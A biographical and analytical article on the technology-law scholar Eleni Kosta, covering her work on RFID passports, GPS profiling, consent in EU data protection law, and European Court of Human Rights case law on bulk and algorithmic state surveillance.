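# Eleni Kosta: career and work in technology law, from KU Leuven to Tilburg

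## Legal training, EU projects and a doctorate on consent at Leuven, 2002 to 2012

Eleni Kosta is a legal scholar who holds the chair in Technology Law and Human Rights at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where she is part of a research group called the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT). She studies state surveillance, privacy and data protection, the last two mainly in electronic communications. She trained as a lawyer in Greece and Germany, then spent seven years at KU Leuven in Belgium, where she worked in EU-funded research and wrote a doctorate on consent. In this field, consent means a person's freely given, specific and informed agreement to the processing of their personal data.

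### The laws and the two courts

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Examples include a name, a passport photograph, and a list of the places a phone has been, as long as someone can connect the list with the phone's owner. Lawyers call the person the "data subject", and whoever decides why and how to process the data the "controller".

While Kosta was at Leuven, the main European law on data protection was the Data Protection Directive of 1995. A directive sets a result that each EU member state must achieve but lets the state word its own national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, replaced the Directive in 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Under both laws, a controller needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, and consent is one of the six. A tax office relies on another, its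 official authority, so it does not need taxpayers' consent.

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 adds rules for electronic communications. It covers cookies, direct marketing, location data and traffic data (who contacted whom, and when).

Kosta's work repeatedly discusses two courts that newcomers often confuse. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from people who believe that a state has violated their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty whose members include many states outside the EU. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, often in response to questions from national courts. Kosta discusses rulings from both in her inaugural address at Tilburg, *Surveilling masses and unveiling human rights* (2017). In *Zakharov v Russia* (2015), the Strasbourg Court ruled on secret surveillance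 in a country that has never belonged to the EU. In *Schrems*, decided the same year, the Luxembourg Court responded to questions from the Irish High Court about the transfer of personal data to the United States, and struck down the EU decision on which many such transfers relied.

### Athens, Hannover, Leuven

Kosta earned a law degree at the University of Athens in 2002 and a master's in public law there in 2004. In 2005 she completed an LL.M. in legal informatics (the law of computing and information technology) at the University of Hannover.

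In the acknowledgments to her inaugural address, Kosta credits her interest in law and technology to Lilian Mitrou, who taught evening classes in Athens and encouraged her to study abroad. Nikolaus Forgó taught her the subject in Hannover. She then moved to the Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and ICT (ICRI) in Leuven, where Jos Dumortier supervised her doctorate. She also thanks Peggy Valcke, a professor at Leuven, for believing in her from the outset.

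The law firm timelex, with which Kosta is associated, lists two posts for her at ICRI, legal researcher and senior research fellow. It also lists her as a member of the bar of Heraklion in Greece.

### A lawyer in a research consortium

Much of her early work came out of FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), a research network that the EU funded under its Sixth Framework Programme. Most of its 24 partners were universities, including Tilburg. The others included IBM's research arm, a Microsoft centre, the technical centre of the French gendarmerie, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and a German data protection authority in Kiel.

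The partners wrote long joint reports, such as FIDIS's *A Holistic Privacy Framework for RFID Applications* (2008). Radio frequency identification (RFID) uses small tags that a device can read by radio, without contact or a line of sight. Kosta was one of nine contributors to the chapters on problems, remedies and conclusions. The legal parts of those chapters cover when the information in a tag counts as personal data, which laws apply to it, what the controller has to tell people and what security it has to provide. Computer scientists wrote most of the rest of the report. The log of drafts lists a first version in April 2007, a restructured legal part in June and a final text in September, with corrections the following spring.

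One of the conclusions required expertise from both professions. A controller can protect its own database but loses control of the tag once a customer takes the tagged item home. The contributors therefore wanted privacy protection built into the tag, but acknowledged that cheap tags could not offer strong privacy on their own. They also found parts of the law too open to interpretation, and called what existed in 2008 a "privacy patchwork".

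### The radio chip in the passport

European states began issuing passports with radio chips in 2004 and 2005. Kosta, Meints and colleagues (2007) examined the design of these passports in *An analysis of security and privacy issues relating to RFID enabled ePassports*. Kosta was the lawyer among the four authors. Two of the others worked at the Kiel data protection authority, and the fourth worked in cybernetics at the University of Reading.

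The chip holds the passport holder's personal details and facial image, and may hold fingerprints. A scheme called Basic Access Control protects this data. At the border, an officer puts the open passport on an optical scanner, which reads a strip of printed characters on the data page. The reader computes a key from the birth date, passport number and expiry date in that strip, and the reader and chip use the key to encrypt the data they exchange. In theory, only someone with the passport in hand can read the chip.

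In practice the key was easy to guess. A random 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, but birth dates and expiry dates are far from random. Kosta and colleagues cite an estimate that the effective length was typically 35 bits, or about 34 billion values, and in some passports only 28 bits, or about 270 million. Testers had broken the protection on a Dutch passport within two hours. Anyone who copies the printed strip can also compute the key without guessing, and in Italy, Slovakia and the Czech Republic travellers had to hand their passports to private parties such as hotels.

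The standard also envisaged passports being read at 10 to 15 centimetres, but testers had read them at 50 or 60, and had listened in on an exchange between a passport and a legitimate reader from up to five metres away. Some chips also broadcast a fixed identification number, which someone with readers in door frames could use to track a passport through a building without decrypting anything. The United States shielded its passports with a metal layer that blocks radio signals (a Faraday cage), but most European countries chose not to.

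A stronger scheme, Extended Access Control, makes the reader prove its identity before the chip releases fingerprints. It left the name, birth date and facial image under the old protection, and border posts outside Europe did not have to support it. The weaknesses mattered more because fingerprints, unlike a stolen bank card, cannot be replaced, and a passport could stay in use for ten years.

Kosta and colleagues note that everything on the chip is personal data, so the Data Protection Directive applies in full. A border guard who reads the chip exercises official authority and needs no consent. A stranger who reads it in secret has no such authority, and they reason that the holder "cannot consent to something of which he has no knowledge". They conclude directly from this that the reading is unlawful. Strictly, a lawyer would first have to rule out the other grounds in the Directive,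 though it is hard to think of one that a passport skimmer could invoke.

The Directive also required controllers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures against unauthorised access. The engineering findings are legally relevant to this requirement, because protection that can be broken in two hours is poor evidence of appropriate measures. The paper's contribution was to collect these attacks, which were other people's work, and consider them alongside the duties of the states that issued the passports.

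For passports already in circulation the authors proposed stopgaps:

- authorities should use the biometrics only to identify international travellers, and private companies should not use the passport to authenticate customers;
- governments should tell citizens about the risks, including the risk of handing the document to a hotel when no law requires it;
- newly issued passports should have the metal shielding at once.

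For the next generation of passports, they wanted a new security design. It might use sensors on the document itself to compare fingerprints, and a chip read by physical contact instead of radio. They called the existing passport's technologies "poorly conceived for its purpose". The paper drew in part on the Budapest Declaration, a public statement FIDIS researchers issued in 2006.

### Six weeks of GPS data

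Travellers have to carry a passport and are not asked to agree to its chip, but phone owners do give consent, usually by pressing a button. In the spring of 2009, FIDIS researchers in Britain, Germany and Belgium, led by Mark Gasson of the University of Reading, carried GPS devices that recorded their movements. FIDIS calls Kosta a "study participant" in its announcement, so she appears to have been one of those tracked as well as the lawyer on the team. Gasson was to discuss the work on BBC Breakfast on 16 May, according to the University of Reading's *Urging mobile users to be aware of data disclosure* (2009). FIDIS's *Normality Mining*, a report on the study, addressed future customers of location services rather than specialists.

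In *Normality Mining* (2011), Gasson, Kosta and colleagues persistently tracked four people in three EU member states for six weeks. They mined the GPS positions for places of interest and built simple profiles from them. They described the results as ranging from "intuitive" to "insightful".

The home address, the workplace and the hours spent at each are the more intuitive examples. Combined over weeks, such facts show how often a person goes out, exercises or eats in restaurants. FIDIS said that one could also use this material to estimate a person's driving safety, social status and even risk of heart disease. Someone who always queues at the same petrol station when a more expensive one nearby has no queue reveals something about their attitude to money.

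Four people are enough to show that a profiler can draw such conclusions, but far too few to show how often they would be right. A phone's location in a bar every Friday night doesn't show what its owner drinks, and the owner may work there. A wrong profile can harm the person as much as a correct one. FIDIS worried that insurers or employers would act on the profile, and an applicant whom an insurer turns down may never learn that time spent in a bar was the reason.

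In the announcement, Kosta pointed out that location data did not count as sensitive data under the Data Protection Directive, which reserved that category for matters such as health, religion and political opinions. A company could therefore use location data as long as the customer consented, and a customer downloading a restaurant guide may tick "OK" without having read the terms. This leaves a gap in the Directive's categories, because the company can use ordinary data to make a guess about the customer's heart, which is much closer to sensitive information. Gasson and colleagues add that the customer may, with the same click, have agreed to let the company pass the data to others. Whether such a click counts as consent is close to the subject of Kosta's doctorate.

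### The thesis and the book on consent

KU Leuven awarded Kosta a Doctor of Laws degree in 2011 for her thesis, *Unravelling consent in European data protection legislation*, which focused on electronic communications. In 2013, by then an assistant professor at Tilburg, she published a 442-page book on the same subject.

Kosta (2013), in *Consent in European Data Protection Law*, concludes that consent "was not an intrinsic notion in the birth of data protection", although many people take it to be the foundation. Legislators brought it in to strengthen the position of the data subject and to give people more control over the collection and use of their information. To show this, Kosta goes back to the work of the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development in the 1970s, and to the first national and regional statutes, in Sweden and Germany. Under the Swedish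 Data Act of 1973, for example, anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed a licence from a public authority, so the main check on the register was an official rather than the people listed in it.

If data protection could start without consent, then its other rules do not depend on consent either. For example, the state does not ask passport holders to agree to the chip, yet it must still secure the chip and use the data only for the purpose for which it collected them. But this history does not determine how much weight consent should have today, because a legislator may have good reasons to add a right late and then make it central.

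The Data Protection Directive defined consent as a freely given, specific and informed indication of a person's wishes. Each part is a separate requirement, and the two FIDIS studies give examples.

- *Freely given* means that the person can refuse. A traveller who needs a passport has no real choice about the chip, and so a state could hardly base the chip on consent.
- *Specific* means that the agreement covers a stated use. A customer who shares a location to find a restaurant has not thereby agreed to an assessment by a car insurer.
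- *Informed* means that the person knows what will happen to the data. Secret reading of a passport fails here at once.
- An *indication* means that the person has to express agreement in some way. How much expression was enough, and whether silence could ever count, remained in dispute.

The Directive also required consent to be "unambiguous" as a ground for processing ordinary data and "explicit" for sensitive data, but it did not explain how the two differ. The lawyers Ustaran and Hordern (2011) attribute the problem to the drafting of the Directive, when the definition changed from one draft to the next, and note that the European Commission was still looking for the right wording in 2011. The differences multiplied because every state had to write the Directive into its own law. According to *Consent in EU Data Protection Law*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, there were at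 least thirty national versions of the various forms of consent, often inconsistent with one another.

The last part of Kosta's book covers electronic communications. The ePrivacy Directive applies the general law's definition of consent to particular acts. A telephone company needs consent to use traffic data for marketing its services, and normally also to use location data for an extra service such as local traffic news. A company generally needs prior consent to send advertising by email (opt-in), but it may email its own customers about similar products until they object (opt-out).

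### A cookie on a laptop

Suppose a woman opens a newspaper's website, and an advertising company wants to store a cookie on her laptop. The cookie is a small file containing a random number that the company will use to recognise the laptop on other sites.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive applies as soon as the company wants to store the file, whether or not the number is personal data, because the rule protects the device. Until 2009 the company had to inform her and offer her a way to refuse. Since an amendment that year, it must give her clear and comprehensive information and get her consent before storing the file. The rule exempts cookies that only serve to transmit a communication and cookies that are strictly necessary for a service she has asked for, such as one that remembers the contents of a shopping basket. The advertising cookie falls under neither exception.

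The next question is whether she has consented. If the newspaper shows a banner with a box already ticked and she reads on without touching it, she may have agreed or may not have noticed it. The 2009 amendment added to the uncertainty by suggesting in its preamble that browser settings could express consent, although most people at the time had never opened those settings. In *Planet49* (2019), a case about a German lottery website, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a ticked box the user has to untick is not valid consent.

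Once the company uses the number to build a profile of her reading, it is also processing personal data and needs a ground for that under the general law. The law thus has two names for the same person, "user" of a device and "data subject". In *The Character of Consent*, Meg Jones, a historian of cookies, asks who is consenting and finds three characters behind the cookie banner: the data subject, the user and, in consumer protection law, the "privacy consumer". Kosta's book deals with the first two and examines what makes their consent valid. The two questions are connected, because when a company tries to satisfy several laws with one button, it is harder for anyone to know what they have agreed to.

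The GDPR settled several of the disputes that Kosta had worked on. Under the regulation, consent must be given by a statement or a clear affirmative action, the controller must be able to prove it, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The GDPR left the separate cookie rule in place. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to move the rules on cookies that involve personal data into the GDPR. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

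## Move to Tilburg, the chair and the 2017 inaugural address

After finishing her Hannover degree in 2005, Kosta spent seven years in Leuven, which puts her move to Tilburg in about 2012. She was there by 2013, when her book on consent came out. She thanks Ronald Leenes for the opportunity to join TILT in the acknowledgments to her inaugural address. A library record at Paderborn University lists her as Assistant Professor of Technology Regulation at Tilburg. According to timelex, she then became an associate professor and later a full professor.

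In 2014 Kosta won a Veni grant from the Dutch Research Council for research on privacy and surveillance. A Veni is a personal grant for researchers who have recently completed a doctorate, according to the University of Twente's *Four UT researchers receive Veni grant*. She was still working on the Veni project when she gave her inaugural address in 2017.

Kosta's chair came from a scheme to bring more women into senior posts. In 2016 about a quarter of Tilburg's professors were women, according to Univers' *12 vacancies for female science talent* (2016). The scheme, named after a former rector, created 19 extra positions from assistant to full professor. Tilburg University's *Philip Eijlander Diversity Program* lists its terms as a five-year appointment with the prospect of a permanent contract, a start-up grant of 10,000 euros, coaching, and research support after pregnancy leave. If the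 university found no fully qualified candidate, it left the post empty. Kosta became a professor on 1 January 2017, according to Tilburg University's press release *Secret surveillance methods in the Digital Age* (2017).

In the address she thanked eight doctoral students by name: Damian Clifford, Dimitra Stefanatou, Irene Kamara, Jef Ausloos, Milda Macenaite, Maša Galič, Lorenzo Dalla Corte and Sascha van Schendel.

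### Three complaints against the United Kingdom

A new professor at Tilburg accepts the chair with a public lecture. Kosta gave hers on 15 December 2017 about the surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had disclosed in 2013. Under two programmes, Prism and Upstream, the NSA collected very large quantities of communications data, and British agencies received some of it. Under a third, Tempora, the British agency GCHQ intercepted traffic on transatlantic fibre-optic cables.

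The campaign group Big Brother Watch and three other applicants complained directly to the Strasbourg Court in September 2013, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and one of its reporters did the same a year later. Ten human rights organisations, including Amnesty International, first complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British body that hears complaints against the intelligence services, and applied to Strasbourg in May 2015. The court joined the three cases and heard them on 7 November 2017, five weeks before Kosta's lecture.

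The British tribunal had given the ten organisations a partial victory. In February 2015 it ruled that the arrangements for receiving American intercepts had breached the Convention until details became public during the proceedings, and that they now complied. Kosta objected that the arrangements had not changed. By the tribunal's reasoning, the lawfulness of surveillance depends on what happens to become public, and people cannot tell from the law whether surveillance is lawful.

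The tribunal also found that GCHQ had kept one organisation's communications longer than its internal rules allowed. The tribunal first identified the organisation as the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, then wrote to the parties to correct the name to Amnesty International.

The agencies intercepted communications under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. A warrant had to name a person or a set of premises unless it was for "external" communications, meaning those sent or received outside the British Islands. An email from London to Birmingham is internal even if it travels through servers abroad. But Charles Farr, a senior Home Office official, told the tribunal that a Google search by someone in Britain may involve two external communications, one to a server abroad and one back. He treated posts on Facebook and Twitter as external too. Kosta concluded that the distinction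 was obsolete and that the law did not let people foresee when the agencies might intercept their communications.

### What makes surveillance lawful

Kosta accepts that the agencies need secret surveillance to protect national security, and that surveillance programmes do not in themselves violate the right to privacy. Her question is what limits the law must place on them. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence, and a state may interfere with them only on three conditions:

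- The interference must be in accordance with the law. People must have access to the law, and it must be clear enough for them to foresee its consequences.
- It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security or the prevention of crime.
- It must be necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to the aim.

Kosta calls the second condition almost a formality because the Strasbourg Court has accepted such a wide range of aims, and she expected the United Kingdom to satisfy it. Most of her analysis concerns the other two conditions.

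To be "foreseeable", a law on secret surveillance must tell people in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may listen in, but it need not let a suspect know when they will do so. The court developed six minimum safeguards in cases about telephone tapping and listed them in *Weber and Saravia v Germany* (2006). The law has to specify the offences that can lead to interception, the categories of people whom the authorities may intercept, and a time limit. It also has to set out how officials examine and store the material, what precautions they take when they share it, and when they must erase it.

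The court did not insist on all six for every technique. In *Uzun v Germany* (2010), it considered GPS tracking less intrusive than visual or acoustic surveillance and applied less strict requirements. Kosta, who had worked on the FIDIS study of GPS tracking, argued that the court would have to look at what a technique can reveal, whatever its type. For instance, records of who contacted whom can be very revealing once an agency combines them.

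Self-learning methods create a further problem because neither a law nor a warrant can describe in advance the patterns they will use to single people out. The German agency in *Weber and Saravia* searched messages for catchwords, which an official can write down beforehand and an overseer can check. If an agency instead runs a machine-learning system on a year of phone records, the system might pick out several hundred people who change their SIM cards and travel in similar ways, a pattern that emerges only during the processing. Kosta called this a great challenge for the court but did not propose a new definition of foreseeability. Lawmakers could still specify the purpose of such a system, the data it may use and who checks the results.

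### Szabó and Vissy v Hungary

The condition of necessity looked even harder to satisfy. In *Szabó and Vissy v Hungary* (2016), the Strasbourg Court considered a law under which the Minister of Justice approved secret anti-terrorist surveillance. It found that a politically responsible member of the government could not provide the necessary guarantees, and that control by an independent body, normally a judge, should be the rule. The court also interpreted "necessary" as "strictly necessary", both in general, to safeguard democratic institutions, and in the particular case, to obtain "vital intelligence in an individual operation".

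Kosta thought it would be almost impossible for algorithmic surveillance to meet the double test, because an agency that collects everyone's records to discover suspects has no individual operation to point to yet, unlike one that wants to read a known suspect's messages. She asked whether the court would keep to the test and so treat such surveillance as a violation of human rights in itself.

The court did not have to answer this in the Hungarian case, because the Hungarian law already failed the established criteria. The judges did mention new technologies and said the existing guarantees needed strengthening.

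### A forecast

In 2014, the privacy scholar Bart van der Sloot had doubted that the Strasbourg Court would admit Big Brother Watch's complaint or that the applicants would win. Kosta replied that recent case law, including the more generous approach to admissibility in *Zakharov v Russia*, made her "more optimistic". She expected the court to declare the interference with privacy unjustified and to give reasons on both lawfulness and necessity.

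She also predicted that British oversight would fail the test. In 2010 the court had approved this oversight for communications within the United Kingdom, but Kosta thought the court had made the requirements stricter in *Zakharov*. She pointed out that the Interception of Communications Commissioner, who supervised the system, could not cancel a warrant.

### The judgments of 2018 and 2021

A Chamber of seven judges ruled first, in September 2018. The applicants won on several points but asked for a rehearing by the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which gave the final judgment in May 2021. Asaf Lubin, in *Big Brother Watch v. UK (Eur. Ct. H.R. Grand Chamber)* (2022), calls it the first Grand Chamber ruling on bulk interception since Snowden. The results below come from two European Court of Human Rights press releases, *Some aspects of UK surveillance regimes violate Convention* (2018) and *UK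 surveillance regime* (2021).

| Complaint | Chamber, 2018 | Grand Chamber, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception: privacy | Violation, 5 votes to 2 | Violation, unanimous |
| Bulk interception: freedom of expression | Violation, 6 to 1 | Violation, unanimous |
| Obtaining communications data from telecom providers: privacy and freedom of expression | Violation, 6 to 1 | Violation, unanimous |
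| Receiving intercepts from foreign agencies: privacy and freedom of expression | No violation | No violation, 12 to 5 |

Kosta was right on the main point, and van der Sloot's pessimism proved mistaken. The Chamber also admitted the two complaints that had bypassed the British tribunal, because the applicants could rely on the court's earlier view that the tribunal offered no effective remedy for a general challenge to the law. But the complaint about foreign intercepts, which covered what Britain received through Prism, failed in both judgments.

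Both the Chamber and the Grand Chamber accepted bulk interception in principle. The Chamber refused the applicants' request to update the six safeguards for new technology, but the Grand Chamber revised them because people now live much more of their lives online than when the court decided *Weber and Saravia*.

Bulk interception, in the Grand Chamber's description, has four stages. An agency first copies the traffic on selected communication links, most of which comes from people of no interest to it. Computers then search this traffic with "selectors", such as an email address, or with more complex queries. An analyst examines the results. Finally, the agency stores and uses the material, and may share it with others. The intrusion grows at each stage, so the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) requires what the judges call "end-to-end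 safeguards":

- A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose and the links that the agency is likely to tap. This body does not have to be a court.
- The authorisation must at least identify the categories of selectors.
- If a selector points to an identifiable person, the agency must justify it in writing and have it checked internally before use.
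- The agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, under the supervision of an independent authority.
- Anyone who suspects interception must have an effective remedy, even if nobody has notified them of it.

National law must also clearly define the grounds for interception, the circumstances in which it can affect an individual, the authorisation procedure, the handling of the material, the precautions for sharing it, the time limits, the supervision, and the review afterwards.

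The British system failed the first three safeguards. The Secretary of State, a minister, issued the warrants; applications did not list categories of selectors; and analysts could use a person's email address without prior internal approval. The first defect resembles the one in *Szabó and Vissy*, where a minister also approved the surveillance. The Grand Chamber praised the Commissioner and the tribunal but found that their work could not make up for the missing controls at the start, so Kosta's prediction about oversight was only partly correct.

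Her argument about external communications did not succeed. The judges acknowledged that the definition was broad enough to cover web browsing and social media use by people in Britain, but they found the law sufficiently foreseeable on this point because the agencies had to choose the links most likely to carry foreign communications of intelligence interest. Senders cannot control the route of a message, so a stricter rule on links would not have helped them foresee interception.

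The Grand Chamber came closer to Kosta's view on communications data. It was not persuaded that collecting such data in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, since an agency can use the data to map a person's contacts, movements and browsing. It applied the same safeguards to both but allowed some differences in the detailed rules.

The Grand Chamber did not include the double test from *Szabó and Vissy* among its general principles. The judges used the ordinary standard, "necessary in a democratic society", and gave states a wide margin to decide whether they need bulk interception. They also considered reasonable suspicion less relevant here than in criminal investigations, because bulk interception is mainly preventive. Agencies that intercept in bulk therefore did not have to meet the requirement that Kosta had thought almost impossible to satisfy.

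Critics regard the new approach as a loosening. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) describes a shift from minimum standards to "a global assessment" of the whole system. Strong controls in one place can then compensate for weak ones elsewhere. The Grand Chamber says that a state may allow bulk interception on fairly wide grounds if the other guarantees are sufficient. But independent authorisation is a firm requirement that was not on the older list of six.

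The ruling covers only the 2000 act, which the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has replaced. It also leaves Kosta's point about self-learning methods largely unanswered. When analysts choose the selectors, an agency can sort them into categories before a search, but a system that finds its own patterns has no selectors to sort until it has run. The independent body could still approve the purpose and the links, and a supervisor could check the results later, but neither could know in advance why the system would pick out a particular person.

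## The 2020 article on algorithmic surveillance by the state

Kosta makes her fullest argument about artificial intelligence in *Algorithmic state surveillance*, which the journal *Regulation & Governance* published online in July 2020 and in print in January 2022. The article examines the problem that people picked out by a state surveillance algorithm may never learn of the interference, and so never complain about it.

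The article's subtitle is *Challenging the notion of agency in human rights*. "Agency" here means a person's capacity to act in defence of their rights, above all by bringing a human rights claim. Kosta argues that European human rights law expects claims to come from an identifiable person with some reason to suspect an interference. Algorithmic surveillance, which uses algorithms (often machine-learned ones) to find patterns in data and sort people into groups of interest, often leaves no such person.

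### Victim status

Article 34 of the Convention allows individuals, non-governmental organisations and groups of individuals to apply to the Strasbourg Court only if they claim to be victims of a violation. Applicants must give their names and normally have to show that a measure affected them personally. This requirement, known as victim status, usually rules out an in abstracto claim, which is a complaint against a law as such, without proof that the authorities applied it to the applicant.

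If the court always insisted on proof, a state could avoid review simply by keeping its surveillance secret. Roman Zakharov, a Russian magazine editor, could not show that anyone had listened to his calls. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the judges nevertheless let him challenge the law itself. They made such claims depend on two conditions:

- The law must be capable of affecting the applicant. Either the applicant belongs to a group that the law targets, or the law exposes every user of a communication service to interception.
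- The applicant's own country must lack an effective remedy for people who suspect surveillance. If it has one, applicants must show that their personal situation puts them potentially at risk.

Zakharov satisfied both. The Russian authorities could intercept the calls of any customer of a Russian mobile provider without telling them, and Russian law gave no effective remedy to people who suspected interception. He therefore did not have to show that he was at any particular risk. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights applied the same approach to bulk interception in Sweden, according to its registry's guide *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025).

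### A nurse and a changing profile

Kosta tests how well two of the court's safeguards, notification and redress, work for algorithmic surveillance. Notification means telling people afterwards that the authorities had them under surveillance. Redress means that a court or similar body can examine a complaint and put things right. With an ordinary phone tap, there is a known person to notify, who can then complain.

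Algorithmic systems can be reactive or pre-emptive. A reactive system responds to something that has happened, for example by raising an alert when a phone calls a number on a watch list. A pre-emptive system uses past data to predict what people may do and flags them before they act. A court could later examine the specific act that triggered a reactive system, whereas a pre-emptive system may flag people only because their records resemble other people's. Both kinds can serve what *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) describes as the deliberate and continuing use of algorithmic decisions to influence behaviour or manage risk.

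Suppose an intelligence service runs a pre-emptive system on a country's phone records. A nurse works nights, has recently changed her SIM card and often calls relatives abroad. In March the system puts her number into a group of 400 numbers whose records resemble those of known suspects. An officer checks her contacts and finds nothing. In April the system recalculates the profile from new data, and her number drops out of the group while others enter it.

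She now has difficulties at every step:

- *Victim status.* She cannot point to any measure against her. The law covers every phone user, so she might challenge it in abstracto, but nothing has happened that would make her think of doing so. If her country has an effective remedy, she must also show that her personal situation puts her at risk. Night shifts and calls to relatives do not look like a risk, and she cannot see the profile that made them one.
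- *Notification.* The service would first have to decide whom to notify. It could be the 400 people in the March group, the few whose records an officer opened, or everyone whose data the system searched. If nobody has linked a number to a name, the service would have to identify its owner just to send the letter, which is a further intrusion.
- *Redress.* If she complains and wins, a court can order the service to delete her records. The system keeps running, and the same kind of error may affect another nurse in May.

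The data behind such a profile can be as ordinary as the GPS positions in the FIDIS tracking study, which Kosta cites.

The difficulty shrinks once the authorities act against someone. If the officer wants to tap the nurse's phone or have the police question her, the service has to find out who she is, and it then has a known person to notify. The European Court of Human Rights has also made victim status easier to establish at that stage. In *A.L. and E.J. v France* (2024), French authorities had retrieved user data from a closed communications network. The court held that people who faced arrest and charges because of this data counted as victims and did not have to admit that they had used the network. Kosta's argument is strongest for people whom a system sorts, and an officer perhaps looks at, without any visible consequence.

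### Claims by campaigners and claims by groups

In Kosta's analysis, in abstracto claims help journalists and campaign groups more than ordinary people. The applicants in the leading cases fit this description. Zakharov chaired the St Petersburg branch of an organisation that monitors media freedom, and campaigners and journalists brought the complaints in *Big Brother Watch*. Such applicants keep up with surveillance law and have access to lawyers. Reporters with confidential sources can also explain why they might interest an intelligence service, as the court requires where national remedies are effective, whereas the nurse has no such explanation.

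Still, she benefits when campaigners win, because the safeguards in *Big Brother Watch* apply to everyone's communications and a state that loses such a case has to change its law. But a ruling on the law does not establish whether the system wronged her in March, and it gives her no remedy if it did.

Another possibility is to let groups claim a right to privacy, as proposed by Bart van der Sloot, whose pessimism about *Big Brother Watch* Kosta had rejected in her inaugural address. Group complaints would suit harms that are hard to describe in an individual complaint. For example, a profile that repeatedly singles out night workers with relatives abroad harms them as a group, even if the effect on each is small.

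Article 34 already mentions groups of individuals, but it means people who apply together and each claim to be victims. The 400 people in the March group do not know one another, or even that the group exists. Nobody could ask them to choose a representative, and the system would have changed the group's membership many times before a court heard the case. An organisation could speak for them, but a judge would have to decide which one, and on what authority. Group claims seem more workable for lasting groups, such as a religious minority, than for groups that exist only in a computation.

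Kosta concludes that focusing on victim status will not solve the problem and that human rights law needs a new way of thinking about agency. She leaves this to further research and does not propose a new test that courts could use to decide who may complain. Scopus, a database of academic literature, lists 17 citations of the article.

### Remedies that need no notification

Whether a new idea of agency is needed depends partly on how much the existing safeguards can do. In *Big Brother Watch*, ten months after Kosta's article appeared online, the European Court of Human Rights held that a remedy may work better if it does not depend on notifying the people under surveillance. States can use a national security exception to avoid notifying them, and in bulk interception they often do not know where a foreign target is.

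If people are not notified that their communications were intercepted, the court requires a body that is independent of the government, follows a fair procedure and hears both sides as far as possible. The body must give reasons, and its decisions must be binding, including orders to stop unlawful interception and destroy material. This answers part of Kosta's objection, because the nurse could complain to such a body on suspicion alone.

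According to Privacy International's *Association Confraternelle de la Judiciaire v France*, the French intelligence law of 2015 authorises algorithmic "black boxes" that automatically process data on telecom and internet companies' networks in real time to detect terrorist threats. Journalists, lawyers and their professional bodies brought 14 applications against the law. In December 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declared them all inadmissible in *Association confraternelle de la presse judiciaire c. France* (2024), because twelve applicants had not tried the French remedies at all and the other two had not raised the Convention when they did.

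In France, anyone can ask an independent commission to check whether the intelligence services have unlawfully used a surveillance technique on them, and can then go to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. Two *Le Monde* journalists asked for a check in November 2015. The commission requested their phone numbers and proof of their subscriptions, and replied in February that it had made sure there was no illegality. The Conseil d'État later answered that it had carried out the check and that no action was necessary, and the journalists did not learn whether anyone had watched them.

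The European Court of Human Rights considered this good enough. Specialised judges at the Conseil d'État can see the secret files, cancel an authorisation, order the destruction of data and award compensation. The commission can only make recommendations, but the prime minister had followed all of them. The Court also accepted that a state may refuse to confirm or deny surveillance.

If the nurse lived in France, she could use this procedure without any evidence. But she would have to think of using it, and the check concerns legality. A lawful system can still put the wrong person in a group, and she would then presumably receive the same answer as the two journalists. The court also did not decide whether the French rules on algorithms contain enough safeguards, because it never reached the merits.

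The decision can also prevent people like her from challenging the law in Strasbourg. Once a country has an effective remedy, an applicant must point to a risk in their personal situation, which someone in a shifting group cannot do. The problem is limited for now, because only five of the 35 states in a comparison the court cited provide this kind of remedy before a court.

Independent oversight can catch errors that individual complaints miss. A supervisor with access to the system could measure how often it picks out the wrong people, check whether it singles out a nationality or religion, and have the records of the whole March group deleted. The supervisor could do this without a complainant or a new idea of agency, but would need technical staff and real powers. People must also be able to complain when the supervisor is weak, as the applicants in *Big Brother Watch* did.

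Good supervision combined with in abstracto claims could therefore address much of what worries Kosta, but it would not give the nurse a part in the process. This may not matter much to someone who thinks human rights law exists mainly to limit the state, but it matters more to someone who thinks each person should be able to call the state to account. Kosta's case for rethinking agency depends largely on the second view.

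So far the court has kept its existing approach. The registry's guide, last updated in August 2025, still sets out the test from *Zakharov*. The court's *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper for a seminar of judges, describes both the regulation of AI and the case law as in their early stages. Its chapters on the case law cover freedom of expression, fair trial and discrimination, and none of their headings mentions victim status.

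### Facial recognition in the Moscow underground

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of this on a public Telegram channel. They identified Glukhin within two days and arrested him at an underground station on 30 August. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

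Glukhin said that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him in the underground. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or to tell him about it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly. The government did not deny using the technology, and the court treated its reliance on a decree about cameras in the underground as an implicit admission. The court unanimously found violations of his rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

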